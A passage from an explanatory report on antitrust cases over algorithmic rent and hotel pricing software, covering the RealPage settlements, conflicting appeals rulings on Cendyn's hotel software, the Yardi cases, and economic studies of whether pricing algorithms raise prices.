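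These messages are probably the case's closest parallel to the emails between Trod and GB eye. They are weaker evidence of a price agreement, because the landlords were describing their plans without clearly promising anything. But they fit the first claim better, because they show competitors exchanging information that each would normally have kept private. RealPage added an antitrust warning to its meetings in late 2022, after press reports about the software.

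The government's third claim, under Section 2, was that RealPage had monopolised, or tried to monopolise, the market for rent-pricing software. The alleged victims of this conduct include other software companies. In its own comparison, RealPage listed two competitors, Yardi and Entrata, with fewer than 250,000 apartments and itself with at least 4 million. One of its executives called its data a "data moat". Its employees discussed why AIRM cost three times as much as a competing product, and noted that several large landlords had turned that product down even when it was free.

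This claim depends heavily on the first one. If landlords could lawfully pool their data, RealPage had built a product customers preferred. Otherwise, its advantage came from unlawful agreements, and a competitor could catch up only by making similar ones.

### What RealPage and the landlords answered

RealPage argued in its defence that its software gave advice based on anonymous data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*, the company said that it combined data from many landlords, that no landlord could see a competitor's prices, and that customers accepted its suggestions less than half the time. The Justice Department largely does not dispute these facts. It accepts that YieldStar and AIRM did not show landlords the individual leases, and its figure for how often customers accepted suggestions is nearly the same. But it argues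 that the software used the leases whether or not anyone saw them.

RealPage also argued that the data had helped tenants. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said that nonpublic rents were typically lower than advertised ones, and that using them had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, Newsday reported. This could happen. If a competitor advertises an apartment at $1,900 but gives one month free on a year's lease, the tenant really pays about $1,742 a month. Software that used only the advertised rent would overestimate the market and might recommend too high a rent. The software could also recommend cuts when a landlord was short of tenants, although the features described above limited those cuts. Studies of actual rents are needed to show whether the software raised rents more than it lowered them. Rising rents alone do not settle the matter, because a shortage of apartments would raise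 them too.

The landlords that settled with the renters also denied wrongdoing. Some of the government's evidence suggests that landlords made their own decisions. In the May 2021 chat, one landlord said that in about a third of its communities YieldStar had been too slow to respond, so it was charging more than the software recommended. That suggests the landlord acted independently of the software, but it is little evidence that it acted independently of the other landlords in the chat.

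### The federal settlements

On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The company would have to limit its use of competitors' nonpublic data, change several features of its software and help the government in its case against the landlords. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reported that the deal included no penalties, damages or admission of wrongdoing. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, criticised the lack of damages and argued that RealPage could still influence rents using public data.

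Under federal law, the public can comment on such a settlement, and a judge must then find that it is in the public interest before it becomes a final judgment. In May 2026 the government was still defending the agreement against a critic's objections, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). It is unclear whether the court has since entered the judgment.

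Four of the six landlords also settled with the Justice Department. The department's list of filings, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, dates the first proposed settlement, with Cortland, to 7 January 2025, the day the landlords became defendants. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, followed on 8 August 2025. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, reached a proposed settlement on 23 December 2025, and Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, did so on 6 July 2026.

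Judge William Osteen of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina approved Greystar's federal settlement on 2 March 2026. According to the court's *Final Judgment* (2026), Greystar consented without a trial, a ruling on any issue, or an admission. The judgment's statement that the complaint "states a claim" against Greystar under Section 1 means only that the alleged facts would amount to a violation if they were true.

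### The renters' settlements

The largest payments came from private lawsuits. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Tennessee handled the combined case.

In July 2026 the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements totalling $359,925,000 in cash. This presumably includes the $50 million that Greystar agreed to pay the renters in 2025. The settlements cover people who rented an apartment in a building licensed to use YieldStar, AIRM or LRO between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants also agreed to change some of their business practices.

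The court gave the settlements final approval in October 2026. It found them fair and adequate without deciding whether anyone fixed rents. The settlement amount is a poor measure of the harm, because defendants sometimes pay to settle weak claims, and renters may accept less than they lost rather than risk getting nothing.

### The cases that continue

Greystar agreed in November 2025 to pay $7 million to nine of the states that had joined the federal lawsuit. LivCor agreed to pay the same states another $7 million. The court had entered the judgment against LivCor by June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

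The states did not join the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, and the company has argued that the settlement leaves them with nothing to sue over. In September 2026 the states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Attorneys general have also brought cases elsewhere, but the renters' settlements limit what they can win. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords, but not money on behalf of their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Kentucky settled with Greystar that month (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*).

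The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million in September, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. In the autumn of 2026, the judge cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for the jury trial of the District's case against RealPage and the remaining landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. No trial has yet decided whether RealPage or any landlord broke the law by using the software this way.

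## Why have courts disagreed about competitors that share a pricing vendor?

Federal appeals courts have ruled twice on competitors that share a pricing vendor, and both cases concerned the same software. Rainmaker developed it for hotels, and Cendyn, a hotel technology company, bought Rainmaker in 2019. Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost their appeal in August 2025, and guests in Atlantic City won theirs in July 2026. Each court had only the guests' complaint, with no evidence about how the software works. Much of the disagreement comes from what the guests' lawyers wrote in those complaints and which claims they chose to defend.

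### The Las Vegas ruling

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group* went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In Bea's summary of the guests' account, each hotel continuously sent the software detailed data on its prices and occupancy, and a program called GuestRev recommended a rate for each room. A hotel could put GuestRev on "autopilot", which sent the rates straight into the hotel's own computer system. Another tool, RevCaster, collected competitors' public prices.

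The guests claimed that the hotels had formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy by agreeing among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. The trial judge found no facts that suggested such an agreement, and the guests abandoned this claim during their appeal. They also claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised room rates on the Las Vegas Strip, and that the court should therefore examine the licences under the rule of reason. This claim did not require the hotels to have agreed with each other.

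Bea rejected this claim without applying the rule of reason. A plaintiff must first show that the contract restrains trade in the market at issue, here hotel rooms on the Strip, and the guests had not done so. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to provide software, but the hotel could reject any recommended rate and use other vendors' programs too. Cendyn, like a hotel's tax adviser, was not part of the supply chain for hotel rooms. If the guests were right, Bea wrote, a hotel that hired someone to paint its dining room might have to defend its room rates in court.

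He also considered whether hotels that take advice from the same source have less reason to compete. Suppose a research firm tells every hotel on the Strip that guests like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging extra for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

Bea noted in the ruling that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among its clients, which the guests had not alleged. He did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control over its prices.

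### The Atlantic City ruling

The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) concerns people who have rented rooms at Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, Borgata or Hard Rock since June 2018. These guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They also alleged, as the Las Vegas guests had not, that the software combined each hotel's nonpublic data with its competitors' data and used all of it to recommend rates to each hotel.

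The trial judge, Karen Williams, had read the guests' complaint differently and dismissed the case in September 2024. Kully and Kadoura (2026), in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, quote her remark that the guests had gone to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply that the software pooled the hotels' data without clearly saying so. The appeals judges found that allegation in several paragraphs of the complaint. In one, the guests say the algorithm analyses a hotel's data "along with" the same type of data from its competitors, so the appeals judges' reading seems more natural.

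The guests relied mainly on circumstantial evidence, so they had to allege parallel conduct and plus factors. For parallel conduct, they alleged that all the hotels used the software during the same period and that their rates and occupancy moved together. Between 2017 and 2019, average rates rose by about $15 to $60, the hotels' combined occupancy fell 8 percent, and their room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more. The court found these allegations sufficient together and did not decide whether either kind of parallel conduct would have been enough alone.

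Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit this pattern. Its rates showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. Its opening might explain some of the empty rooms at the other hotels, although a new competitor would normally push rates down.

The hotels argued that joint action was unlikely because they had started using the software at different times over fourteen years. The court answered that it did not matter when each hotel had bought the software, because the alleged conspiracy concerned how the hotels used it from 2018. The court added that a program that learns from data might become useful for coordination only after enough competitors have supplied their data.

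The first plus factor was motive. The casino-hotels had struggled with debt and weak cash flow for years after the 2008 recession, and they operated in a market that had few sellers and was hard to enter. The court acknowledged that motive proves little by itself, because such a market also favours tacit coordination.

The guests also alleged that the hotels acted against their own interests by not cutting rates as their rooms emptied. The court gave this great weight because hotel guests also gamble. It cited state reports showing that casinos brought in 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 and about 55 percent in 2019, while rooms brought in 11 and 19 percent. Suppose a hotel rents 800 rooms a night at $150, and each occupied room brings in another $100 from gambling. Leaving costs aside, the hotel makes $200,000 a night. If it cut the rate to $130 and rented 900 rooms, it would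 make $207,000. A hotel without a casino would make $3,000 less a night after the same cut.

Since no hotel cut its rates, the court inferred collusion and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation". That conclusion seems too strong. The hotel in the example makes $207,000 only if its competitors don't change their rates. If they match the cut and it rents just 820 rooms, it makes $188,600, less than if it hadn't cut. Gambling makes a price cut more tempting, but it doesn't rule out tacit coordination. The Las Vegas guests had similarly argued that the hotels stopped trying to fill their rooms and began charging more for fewer of them. Bea replied that economists expect a firm to maximise its profit.

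The allegations about what the hotels knew were probably more important. According to the guests, Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they would have access to one another's nonpublic data and could charge much more than any of them could alone. Each hotel allegedly knew that its recommendations were based on its competitors' data, and that its competitors knew this too. The film distributors in the Texas case were in much the same position once they had read O'Donnell's letter. The guests also cited a Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition became fierce, and discussions the company led for hotel managers on avoiding price wars.

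The Third Circuit accepted that competitors may sometimes exchange information lawfully. But an exchange can make price-fixing easier, and the court thought firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from sensitive data in circumstances like these. The guests also alleged that the hotels had suddenly changed how they priced rooms and had chances to conspire at industry events. The events are weak evidence, since competitors in most industries attend the same conferences.

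### Acceptance rates and overrides

The Atlantic City hotels argued that they could not have handed their pricing to Cendyn, because each could override any recommendation. The Third Circuit replied that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always keep to the agreement. It also relied on the allegation that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. Only certain employees could override a rate, they were supposed to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often they did. The court said the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

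The 90 percent figure calls for some caution. The Las Vegas guests also cited it, relying on Cendyn's website and marketing materials, but Bea noted that the record did not contain the actual rate for the hotels in that case. He also pointed out that a hotel might follow the software's advice simply because it trusts the software.

In the RealPage cases, the acceptance rate varied widely depending on who measured it. The renters alleged, in Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw's summary, that landlords had to be willing to accept at least 80 to 90 percent of RealPage's recommendations. That is about twice the rate RealPage counted, but close to the Justice Department's widest measure, which counted rents further from the recommendation as accepted. A judge who has only a complaint can't tell how its figure was measured.

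Williams had also faulted the Atlantic City guests for not explaining how the algorithm used the hotels' data. The appeals judges considered this unreasonable because Cendyn's code is secret and the guests could obtain it only through discovery. The judges stressed that they were making no finding about how the software works.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

The complaints described the same product in similar terms, except on the question of pooled data.

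| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software pool nonpublic data? | Guests did not allege it | Guests alleged it |
| When the hotels adopted it | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90 percent, from Cendyn's marketing | 90 percent, attributed to the hotels in the case |
| Override | Possible with permission | Possible with permission, but only in extreme circumstances, and Cendyn kept score |
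| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix rates through Cendyn |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), considers the rulings largely reconcilable. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, say they arguably conflict, because two courts reached opposite results about the same vendor, product and industry. The Atlantic City casinos had told the Third Circuit that the Las Vegas claims were "nearly identical" to those against them, according to Law360's *Cornish-Adebiyi et al v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc. et al*.

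Arnold & Porter is probably right on the law, because a judge could follow both rulings without contradiction. Bea assumed that the hotels had no agreement with one another, because the guests had dropped that claim, while the Third Circuit had to decide whether the guests had plausibly alleged one. The Nevada trial judge did reject a hub-and-spoke claim much like the one that survived in New Jersey, but the Ninth Circuit never reviewed that part of the decision.

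The disagreement about the facts is harder to explain. Unless Cendyn changed the software or set it up differently in the two cities, the software used one hotel's private data to price another's rooms in both cities or in neither. If discovery in New Jersey shows that it did, the Las Vegas guests may have lost partly because their lawyers failed to allege something true. If discovery shows that it didn't, the Atlantic City guests will lose the allegation their case most depends on.

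The two courts also viewed pricing software differently. Bea compared it to market research, while the Third Circuit warned that AI can let competitors coordinate prices "without ever communicating with each other". Kully and Kadoura criticise the Third Circuit for relying on general observations about algorithms that were not in the complaint. They think this made the judges less critical of the guests' allegations, and that plaintiffs will get past a motion to dismiss more easily if other courts do the same.

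The Supreme Court declined to review *Gibson* on 20 April 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. In August, Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City casinos to ask the Court to review their case too. It is unclear whether the casinos have done so. The justices might prefer to wait until discovery has established the facts, or until more appeals courts have ruled.

### The rent-software rulings

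Trial judges have disagreed about more than whether a case should continue. In December 2023 Crenshaw, who handled the renters' lawsuits against RealPage in Tennessee, refused to dismiss the main case. The landlords had argued that the renters must meet the *Monsanto* test by alleging facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action, but Crenshaw held that the test applies only after discovery. Otherwise, almost no private plaintiff could bring a conspiracy case, since people seldom conspire in the open.

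Crenshaw thought the best evidence of an agreement was that each landlord had given RealPage its private data, knowing that RealPage required the same from competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. He reasoned that a landlord would benefit from this only if it knew it would get the use of its competitors' data in return. This argument is good but perhaps not conclusive, because once many landlords have joined, another might decide on its own that access to the pooled data is worth sharing its own.

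Crenshaw was stricter about what counts as direct evidence. An executive at ECI Group, a landlord, had said in a RealPage case study that "we are all technically competitors" but that LRO "helps us to work together". Crenshaw considered the remark significant but not an admission of price-fixing, because he would have to infer that the landlords had an unlawful purpose.

Crenshaw also chose the rule of reason over the per se rule. *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) sets out his reasons. The renters had not alleged that the landlords expressly agreed with one another or gave RealPage complete control over their rents, and they had not specified when each landlord joined the conspiracy. He also noted that economists had not yet studied this way of setting prices enough to show that it always harms competition.

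*Duffy* was a similar lawsuit against Yardi Systems, another seller of rent-pricing software, and ten landlords. Judge Robert Lasnik allowed it to continue in December 2024. The renters alleged that Yardi had advertised rents above the competitive level to landlords who would share their private data and generally accept its prices. Lasnik treated this as an invitation to join a common plan, and each new licence as an acceptance. The Supreme Court had reasoned the same way about the film distributors.

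Lasnik then disagreed with Crenshaw and applied the per se rule. He held that if renters have plausibly alleged that competitors agreed to fix prices, the judge should assume the agreement exists when choosing between the two tests. Whether the renters can prove it is a separate question. He also held that the choice doesn't depend on whether the competitors used a new method. Holland & Knight (2024) described the decision as a departure from every earlier ruling on algorithmic collusion.

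Lasnik's reasoning is sound if the landlords agreed to charge the rents the software produced. Crenshaw's caution makes more sense if they agreed only to pool their data and consult the same program. That would be closer to an exchange of information, which courts usually judge by the rule of reason. The same complaint can often support either description, but renters have much more to prove under the rule of reason.

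In *Mach v. Yardi*, a case under California's antitrust statute, a third judge, Michael Markman, had the software's code to consider. He had at first let the renters' case continue for much the same reasons as Lasnik. The two sides then agreed to start discovery by examining only whether and how Yardi's software used one customer's data to recommend rents to another. Yardi gave the renters the source code of the program, which it had renamed from RENTmaximizer to Revenue IQ.

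Markman's order of 6 October 2025, attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Final Judgment* (2025), ended the case. He found that the program did not and could not use data entered by one landlord to recommend rents to another. It could compare a landlord's apartments with those in other buildings, but the landlord typically chose three to five buildings for the comparison. The renters had alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords gave up their data to benefit from everyone else's. Yardi collected some of the rents for its databases by having agents phone landlords and pretend to be looking for an apartment. Markman thought these calls looked like the exact opposite of such a deal, since Yardi was taking the information without the landlords' agreement.

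One optional feature did draw on wider data. It forecast how many of a landlord's apartments would be available in 30 days by weighting the landlord's own records using nationwide trends, which included prices. Markman evidently did not regard this as sharing one landlord's private data with another. AIRM also used parameters that RealPage had estimated from many landlords' records, although it drew on nearby competitors' actual rents as well. Courts may eventually have to decide whether a program "uses" competitors' data if it has only learned from that data.

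After seeing the code, the renters argued instead that it didn't matter what data the program used, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm and beat the market. Markman rejected this too. The landlords had licences with Yardi, but he saw no evidence that they had agreed with each other. He also adopted Bea's view that competitors who buy advice from the same company have as much incentive to compete as before.

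*Mach* was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach a decision at summary judgment, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025). The ruling came from a state trial court, so it does not bind federal judges. But it involved the same program as *Duffy*, where Lasnik had to accept the renters' allegation that the software used competitors' data. He warned that the landlords might later show they had provided no sensitive information. The Atlantic City guests could face the same problem when they see Cendyn's code.

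### Is pooled data the right test?

Kully and Kadoura see a consensus emerging from these cases. A claim that competitors agreed with one another can survive a motion to dismiss if plaintiffs allege that the competitors gave a vendor sensitive nonpublic data and that the vendor pooled it to recommend prices. Without that allegation, the claim will probably fail.

Critics of the hotel dismissals think the judges paid too little attention to the information the hotels had handed over. The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the Atlantic City guests, emphasised that the hotels had knowingly shared sensitive information and accepted nearly all the software's recommendations. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* argued that the law against collusion should apply equally whether competitors deal with one another directly or through software. The Third Circuit made a similar point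 by quoting Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She had argued that if "a guy named Bob" couldn't collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably couldn't either.

The main defence of *Gibson* is that firms need to be able to buy good tools even if their competitors already have them. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formula in a spreadsheet, or retailers by buying the same market survey. The Third Circuit took the warning seriously but thought the comparison ignored the pooled data. Better software may also make markets more competitive. The court cited a study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker that found better demand forecasts make a seller more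 tempted to undercut its competitors when customers will pay high prices.

Pooled data is useful evidence because a firm would not normally help its competitors set their prices. But a vendor can keep prices high without pooling data. Ann and Ben's repricing programs held the price of a poster at $10 using only prices that anyone could see. If they had bought those programs from one vendor, which had set them never to undercut its other customers, the price would be the same, but nobody could allege that the vendor had pooled private data.

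If Ann and Ben had each bought the program independently, *Gibson* would probably protect them. To show an agreement, a plaintiff would need evidence that both knew about the setting and signed up because they expected the other to use it too. The California renters made a version of this argument after their original one failed because of the code, but they had no evidence of such an understanding among the landlords.

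## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

Economists have studied pricing software at German petrol stations, in American apartment buildings and in online shops, and found in each case that it can raise prices. Working out why is harder, because software can raise prices without any coordination.

Suppose a landlord rents out six apartments at $1,700 each and aims never to have an empty one. A new program calculates that six tenants would pay $1,800. The rent rises by nearly 6 percent, but only because it was too low before. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes keeping the building full as a common rule of thumb in real estate.

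Prices are best compared with the competitive benchmark, the price that results when each seller responds best to its rivals in a single round. Software that corrects underpricing raises a price towards that benchmark, while coordination raises it above, to a supracompetitive price. Nobody can observe the benchmark directly, so researchers have to infer it.

Sellers who buy pricing software also differ from those who don't. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, buildings with the software were about 15 years newer than the others and much more likely to have a pool, so their rents would have been higher anyway.

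### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany publishes the stations' prices, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how the software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, explain the method in a shorter article. For each station they looked at four things:

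- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to a rival's change
- how it responded to crude oil prices
- how it responded to local weather

They found the week when each of these changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four weeks fell within a month of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when software companies were promoting the new tools.

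A station might buy software just when its business is about to improve, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for head office's support. Stations with more of that support were more likely to adopt it, regardless of local conditions. This reduces the bias unless the brand changed something else about its pricing at the same time.

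By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. The percentage effect on the pump price is much smaller. For a station that earns 8 cents a litre, a 15 percent increase in margin adds little more than a cent to the price of a litre.

The economists then compared stations with local rivals to stations without any. A station on its own has nobody to coordinate with, but it can still misjudge demand. If the software only corrected such mistakes, these local monopolies should have gained from it too. The published study found higher margins only at stations with rivals.

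This isn't conclusive, because setting a price is harder when a rival might react, so the software may simply have had more mistakes to correct at those stations. The results for the smallest markets are more persuasive. In an earlier draft, Assad and the others found that average margins in two-station markets rose by 28 percent when both stations adopted the software but did not change when only one did. Clark and Ershov give a later figure of almost 40 percent for markets of two or three stations where all adopted, compared with markets where none did. If the software merely helped a station price well against its rival, the first adopter should have gained something before the second adopted, although a loss at the other station could have hidden that gain in the average.

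In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations also became more likely to cut their own prices immediately after a rival did, but not more likely to follow an increase. Such quick responses discourage price cuts, as with the two stations across the road from each other.

The main weakness is that the economists never saw the software. Some stations they counted as adopters may have hired a new manager instead, though such random errors would usually hide an effect rather than create one. They also could not tell whether two neighbouring stations had bought the same program, so a shared vendor might have coordinated its clients' prices, or two separate programs might have settled on high prices by themselves. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any station or software company broke the law.

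### Apartment rents from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim had better information about who used the software. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media pages to find out which management companies had adopted which program, and when. They matched this with yearly asking rents and occupancy for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, a third of the apartments in their data were in buildings that used pricing software, nearly all of it from RealPage.

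They wanted to separate the effect of software responding to demand faster than a landlord does from the effect of software setting the rents that are most profitable for its users as a group. In a boom, both effects raise rents and leave more apartments empty, so they are hard to tell apart. In a slump, faster software would cut rents sooner and fill more apartments, while coordinating software would keep rents up.

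The first effect was visible during the Great Recession. In 2009, buildings using the software charged nearly 4 percent less than similar buildings in the same area and seem to have been slightly fuller. By 2015 they charged almost 3 percent more and had more vacancies. RealPage's claim that its software sometimes lowers rents therefore has some support, at least for the recession.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods where few buildings used a pricing program with neighbourhoods where many did. If the software only responds faster to demand, landlords without it will charge too little in a boom and draw tenants away from those who have it. As more landlords adopt it and raise their rents, the earlier users should see both their rents and their occupancy rise. If users coordinate, their rents should rise and their occupancy fall.

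The data fit the second pattern. An increase in YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's apartments from zero to 100 percent was associated with rents about 4 percent higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower among its users. For LRO the figures were about 7 percent and 5.6 points. The spread of one program had no clear effect on users of the other. But rising local costs could produce the same pattern, because landlords whose buildings become more expensive to run will charge more and lose some tenants.

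To deal with costs, Calder-Wang and Kim used data from ten cities to model how renters choose apartments. On average, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1 percent, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because tenants have fewer places to go. Landlords who maximise their profit as a group would therefore charge more than landlords who each maximise their own.

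The model can't show directly whether the landlords were competing or coordinating, because nobody outside a building knows its costs. A landlord charging $1,800 in rent could have costs of about $1,250 and be competing, or costs of $1,200 and be coordinating. So the economists calculated the costs implied by each assumption and checked which were more plausible. For example, a building's maintenance bill shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, so if the implied costs vary with the competition, the assumption behind them is probably wrong.

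For 2009 to 2017, this test favoured joint profit maximisation over competition among YieldStar users, and separately among LRO users. It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage bought LRO, it could not distinguish full coordination among all users from competition.

The LRO result is surprising because LRO relied mainly on competitors' public rents. If its users' rents were above competitive levels, a program may not need pooled private data to raise rents, and courts that focus on such data would miss some harmful software. The test may instead have picked up something other than coordination.

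One possible explanation is a mistake in the software. Rents are high and buildings are full in a boom, so a program that learned from those records without allowing for the boom might underestimate how strongly higher rents deter tenants. It would then recommend rents that were too high for a landlord acting alone, and these could look like the rents that coordinating landlords would charge. Calder-Wang and Kim mention this possibility. They did not have access to the algorithms, and they say their findings cannot show whether anyone broke the law, though a positive result might help justify an investigation or serve as a plus factor.

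They estimate that tenants paid about $25 a month extra in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the average rent in their sample. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. If all of RealPage's customers had coordinated fully after the merger, the extra cost would have been $53 a month.

The data also end before RealPage introduced AIRM in 2020, so they can't show the effect of the program at the centre of the government's case. They identify each building's manager in 2019, and the study treats that company as the manager in all earlier years, so some buildings count as users too early. This probably makes coordination harder to detect. The test only compares how well two models fit the data, and both could be wrong.

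### The White House estimate of $70 a month

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (December 2024) gave a much larger figure. It estimated that coordination through RealPage's software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month in 2023, or 4 percent of their rent. The estimated total was $3.8 billion, which implies about 4.5 million apartments.

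The Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains the calculation, which is easiest to follow using an imaginary city where the average rent is $1,800 and landlords use one program to price 20 percent of the apartments in larger buildings.

1. The Council took two numbers from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. When one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses 4.79 percent of its tenants. When all buildings do so, they lose 1.93 percent. The landlords who share the program fall somewhere in between. Since they have a fifth of the apartments, the Council goes a fifth of the way from the first number to the second and gets 4.22.
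2. For a seller that maximises its profit, (price − cost) / price = 1 / this number. One divided by 4.22 is 23.7 percent, so the landlords' margin is $427 and their cost is $1,373.
3. A landlord acting alone would use 4.79 instead, which gives a margin of 20.9 percent. With the same cost of $1,373, the rent would be $1,736.
4. The difference between $1,800 and $1,736 is $64 a month, which is the estimated cost of coordination.

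The Council repeated this calculation for each metropolitan area, adjusting it where landlords used both of RealPage's main products, and averaged the results. The answer depends heavily on the share of apartments, so the estimates vary widely from place to place. If the share were 40 percent in the imaginary city, the answer would be $149. Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024) reported an estimate of an extra $181 a month for tenants in Atlanta.

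The second step assumes that $1,800 is already a coordinated rent. If the landlords were in fact competing, the true cost of coordination would be zero, but the formula would still give $64. The Council acknowledged that it was assuming coordination and cited Calder-Wang and Kim's research in support. Its $70 is therefore an estimate of what coordination would cost if it happened, not separate evidence that landlords coordinated.

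Even so, the Council's $64 estimate may be too high. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is about a third as large. Their newer estimates of how tenants respond to rents don't explain the gap, since putting them into the Council's formula would raise the $64 to about $109. Some of the difference comes from the years and cities covered, but the straight line in the first step probably contributes too. In the full model, 79 percent of tenants who leave a building in the data move to housing outside the data, such as a smaller building. Landlords who share a program therefore win relatively few tenants from one another, and gain less by coordinating than the straight line implies.

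The Council thought its total was more likely to be too low than too high, because it left out the effect on landlords without the software, who also raise their rents when their competitors do. Calder-Wang and Kim left this effect out too.

RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). Doane, Froeb and colleagues raise a more substantial objection in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. They argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating because their buildings are nearly full. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

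Suppose a landlord raises the rent and ten tenants want to move to the building next door, which has only two empty apartments. Because at most two can move there, the landlord can already charge a high rent, and an agreement with the neighbour would add little. In simulations by Doane and colleagues, the gain from coordination shrinks as buildings fill up. Average occupancy in American apartments was 94.3 percent in February 2026. Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts lower rents, because a landlord who is unsure about future demand may hold an apartment empty in the hope of a richer tenant. A reliable forecast gives the landlord less reason to do so.

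This is a good reason to doubt large estimates, and the Council's formula doesn't account for full buildings. But landlords partly choose how full their buildings are. Calder-Wang and Kim found more vacancies where more landlords shared a program, and RealPage's software sometimes recommended leaving an apartment empty. Doane and colleagues' results also come from a model, so they show only what could happen. They consider a rise of about 1.5 percent small compared with a typical cartel's overcharges, but it adds up to a lot of money when millions of people pay it every month.

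### Fast repricing in online shops

The research on online shops covers simpler software, mostly repricers like Ann and Ben's, which usually don't learn. Calder-Wang and Kim cite two studies that found repricers can raise prices: Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022).

Brown and MacKay's explanation depends on one seller changing prices faster than another. Suppose Cara and Dan sell posters that cost them $4 each. Cara changes her price once a week, while Dan's program checks it every hour and charges 10 cents less. At $8, Cara sells 30 posters a day to people who prefer her shop and makes $120. If Dan's price were fixed, she could cut hers to $6, sell 70 posters and make $140. But Dan's program would drop to $5.90 within the hour, so she would sell only 35 posters and make $70.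 She therefore stays at $8, and Dan charges $7.90.

Both petrol-station owners could react quickly, but here only Dan needs to, and he doesn't have to threaten or promise anything. Cara knows his program will undercut her whatever she charges, so she gains little from a low price.

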